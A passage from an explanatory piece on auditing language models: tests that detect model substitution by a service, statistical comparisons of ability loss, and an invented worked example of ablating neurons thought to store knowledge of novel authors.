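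*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, including some that the model consistently gets wrong. The test detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged services. In a field audit, it flagged 7 of 28 services. Although the questions are factual, the test checks for the reference model's own answers, including its mistakes, so a service that corrected those mistakes would look suspicious. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) goes further and identifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers, which reflects habits such as favouring a particular number when asked for a random one.

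A customer who wants to know whether a service has become less able still needs labelled questions and a paired test. If the original weights are public, the customer can run them for comparison. Otherwise, the customer needs to have saved the service's earlier answers to the same questions.

### From the audit question to the conclusion

The design of an audit follows from what the auditor wants to claim.

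| Audit question | Measure | Text | Control | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the same model? | KL, total variation or an equality test | any text, including near-tied prompts | the reference compared with itself | the outputs differ, or the test found no difference |
| Can it replace the original without changing results? | token flips and answer flips | text from the intended use | repeated runs of the reference | this share of outputs will change |
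| Is it worse at a task? | McNemar's test, with a tolerance set in advance | labelled questions, the same for both models | the same prompts, software and scoring | it is worse, it is no worse than the tolerance, or the test is too small to tell |
| Did the intervention target one ability? | a battery of tasks at several doses | general text for KL, separate questions for each ability | random interventions with the same KL | this ability suffered more than general damage explains |
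| Is the ability gone? | score after better prompts and brief retraining | questions that the retraining does not answer | the original and an ignorant model, both retrained | these methods did, or did not, recover it |

In an invented example, a researcher believes that 300 neurons store a language model's knowledge of who wrote which novel, and sets them to zero. On general web text, the KL between two runs of the original model is 0.001 nats, and the KL between the original and ablated models is 0.020. The ablation has clearly changed the model, but both of Nikolić and colleagues' cut-offs for near-baseline models are higher than 0.020, so an auditor who measured only the KL might expect no loss worth investigating.

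The auditor makes 20 random ablations in the same layers, adjusting the number of ablated neurons until each also has a KL of about 0.020. The auditor then tests every model on 1,000 questions for each of four abilities.

| Ability | Losses | Gains | Change (points) | z | Change in random ablations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of novels | 180 | 30 | −15.0 | 10.4 | −2.5 to +0.4 |
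| Other general knowledge | 62 | 48 | −1.4 | 1.3 | −2.2 to +0.6 |
| School mathematics | 75 | 45 | −3.0 | 2.7 | −4.1 to −1.2 |
| Following a set format | 21 | 19 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.9 to +0.7 |

Knowledge of authors fell far more than in any random ablation. The loss in mathematics is also real, but random ablations caused losses of the same size, so it isn't evidence that these neurons have a special role in mathematics. Other general knowledge could have fallen by up to about 3 points, so if the auditor had set a tolerance of 2 points, this test would be too small to show that the ability was unharmed. The format test does meet that tolerance, so badly formatted answers probably didn't cause the drop in knowledge of authors.

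At half strength, the KL is 0.005, the score for knowledge of authors falls by 5 points, and the other three scores barely change. This is evidence that the effect is specific to knowledge of authors, since the loss appears before any sign of general damage.

To find out whether the knowledge is gone, the auditor keeps the neurons at zero, retrains the model briefly on half of the novels and tests it on the other half, where it scores 74%. After the same retraining, the original model scores 82%, and a similar model that never learned about these novels scores 27%. The share recovered is (74 − 27) / (82 − 27), or about 85%.

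The auditor can report that removing these neurons lowers accuracy on questions about who wrote a novel by 12 to 18 points (a 95% interval), and that general damage does not explain the loss. The researcher's original claim that the neurons store this knowledge is too strong, because the model recovered most of it while the neurons were still switched off.
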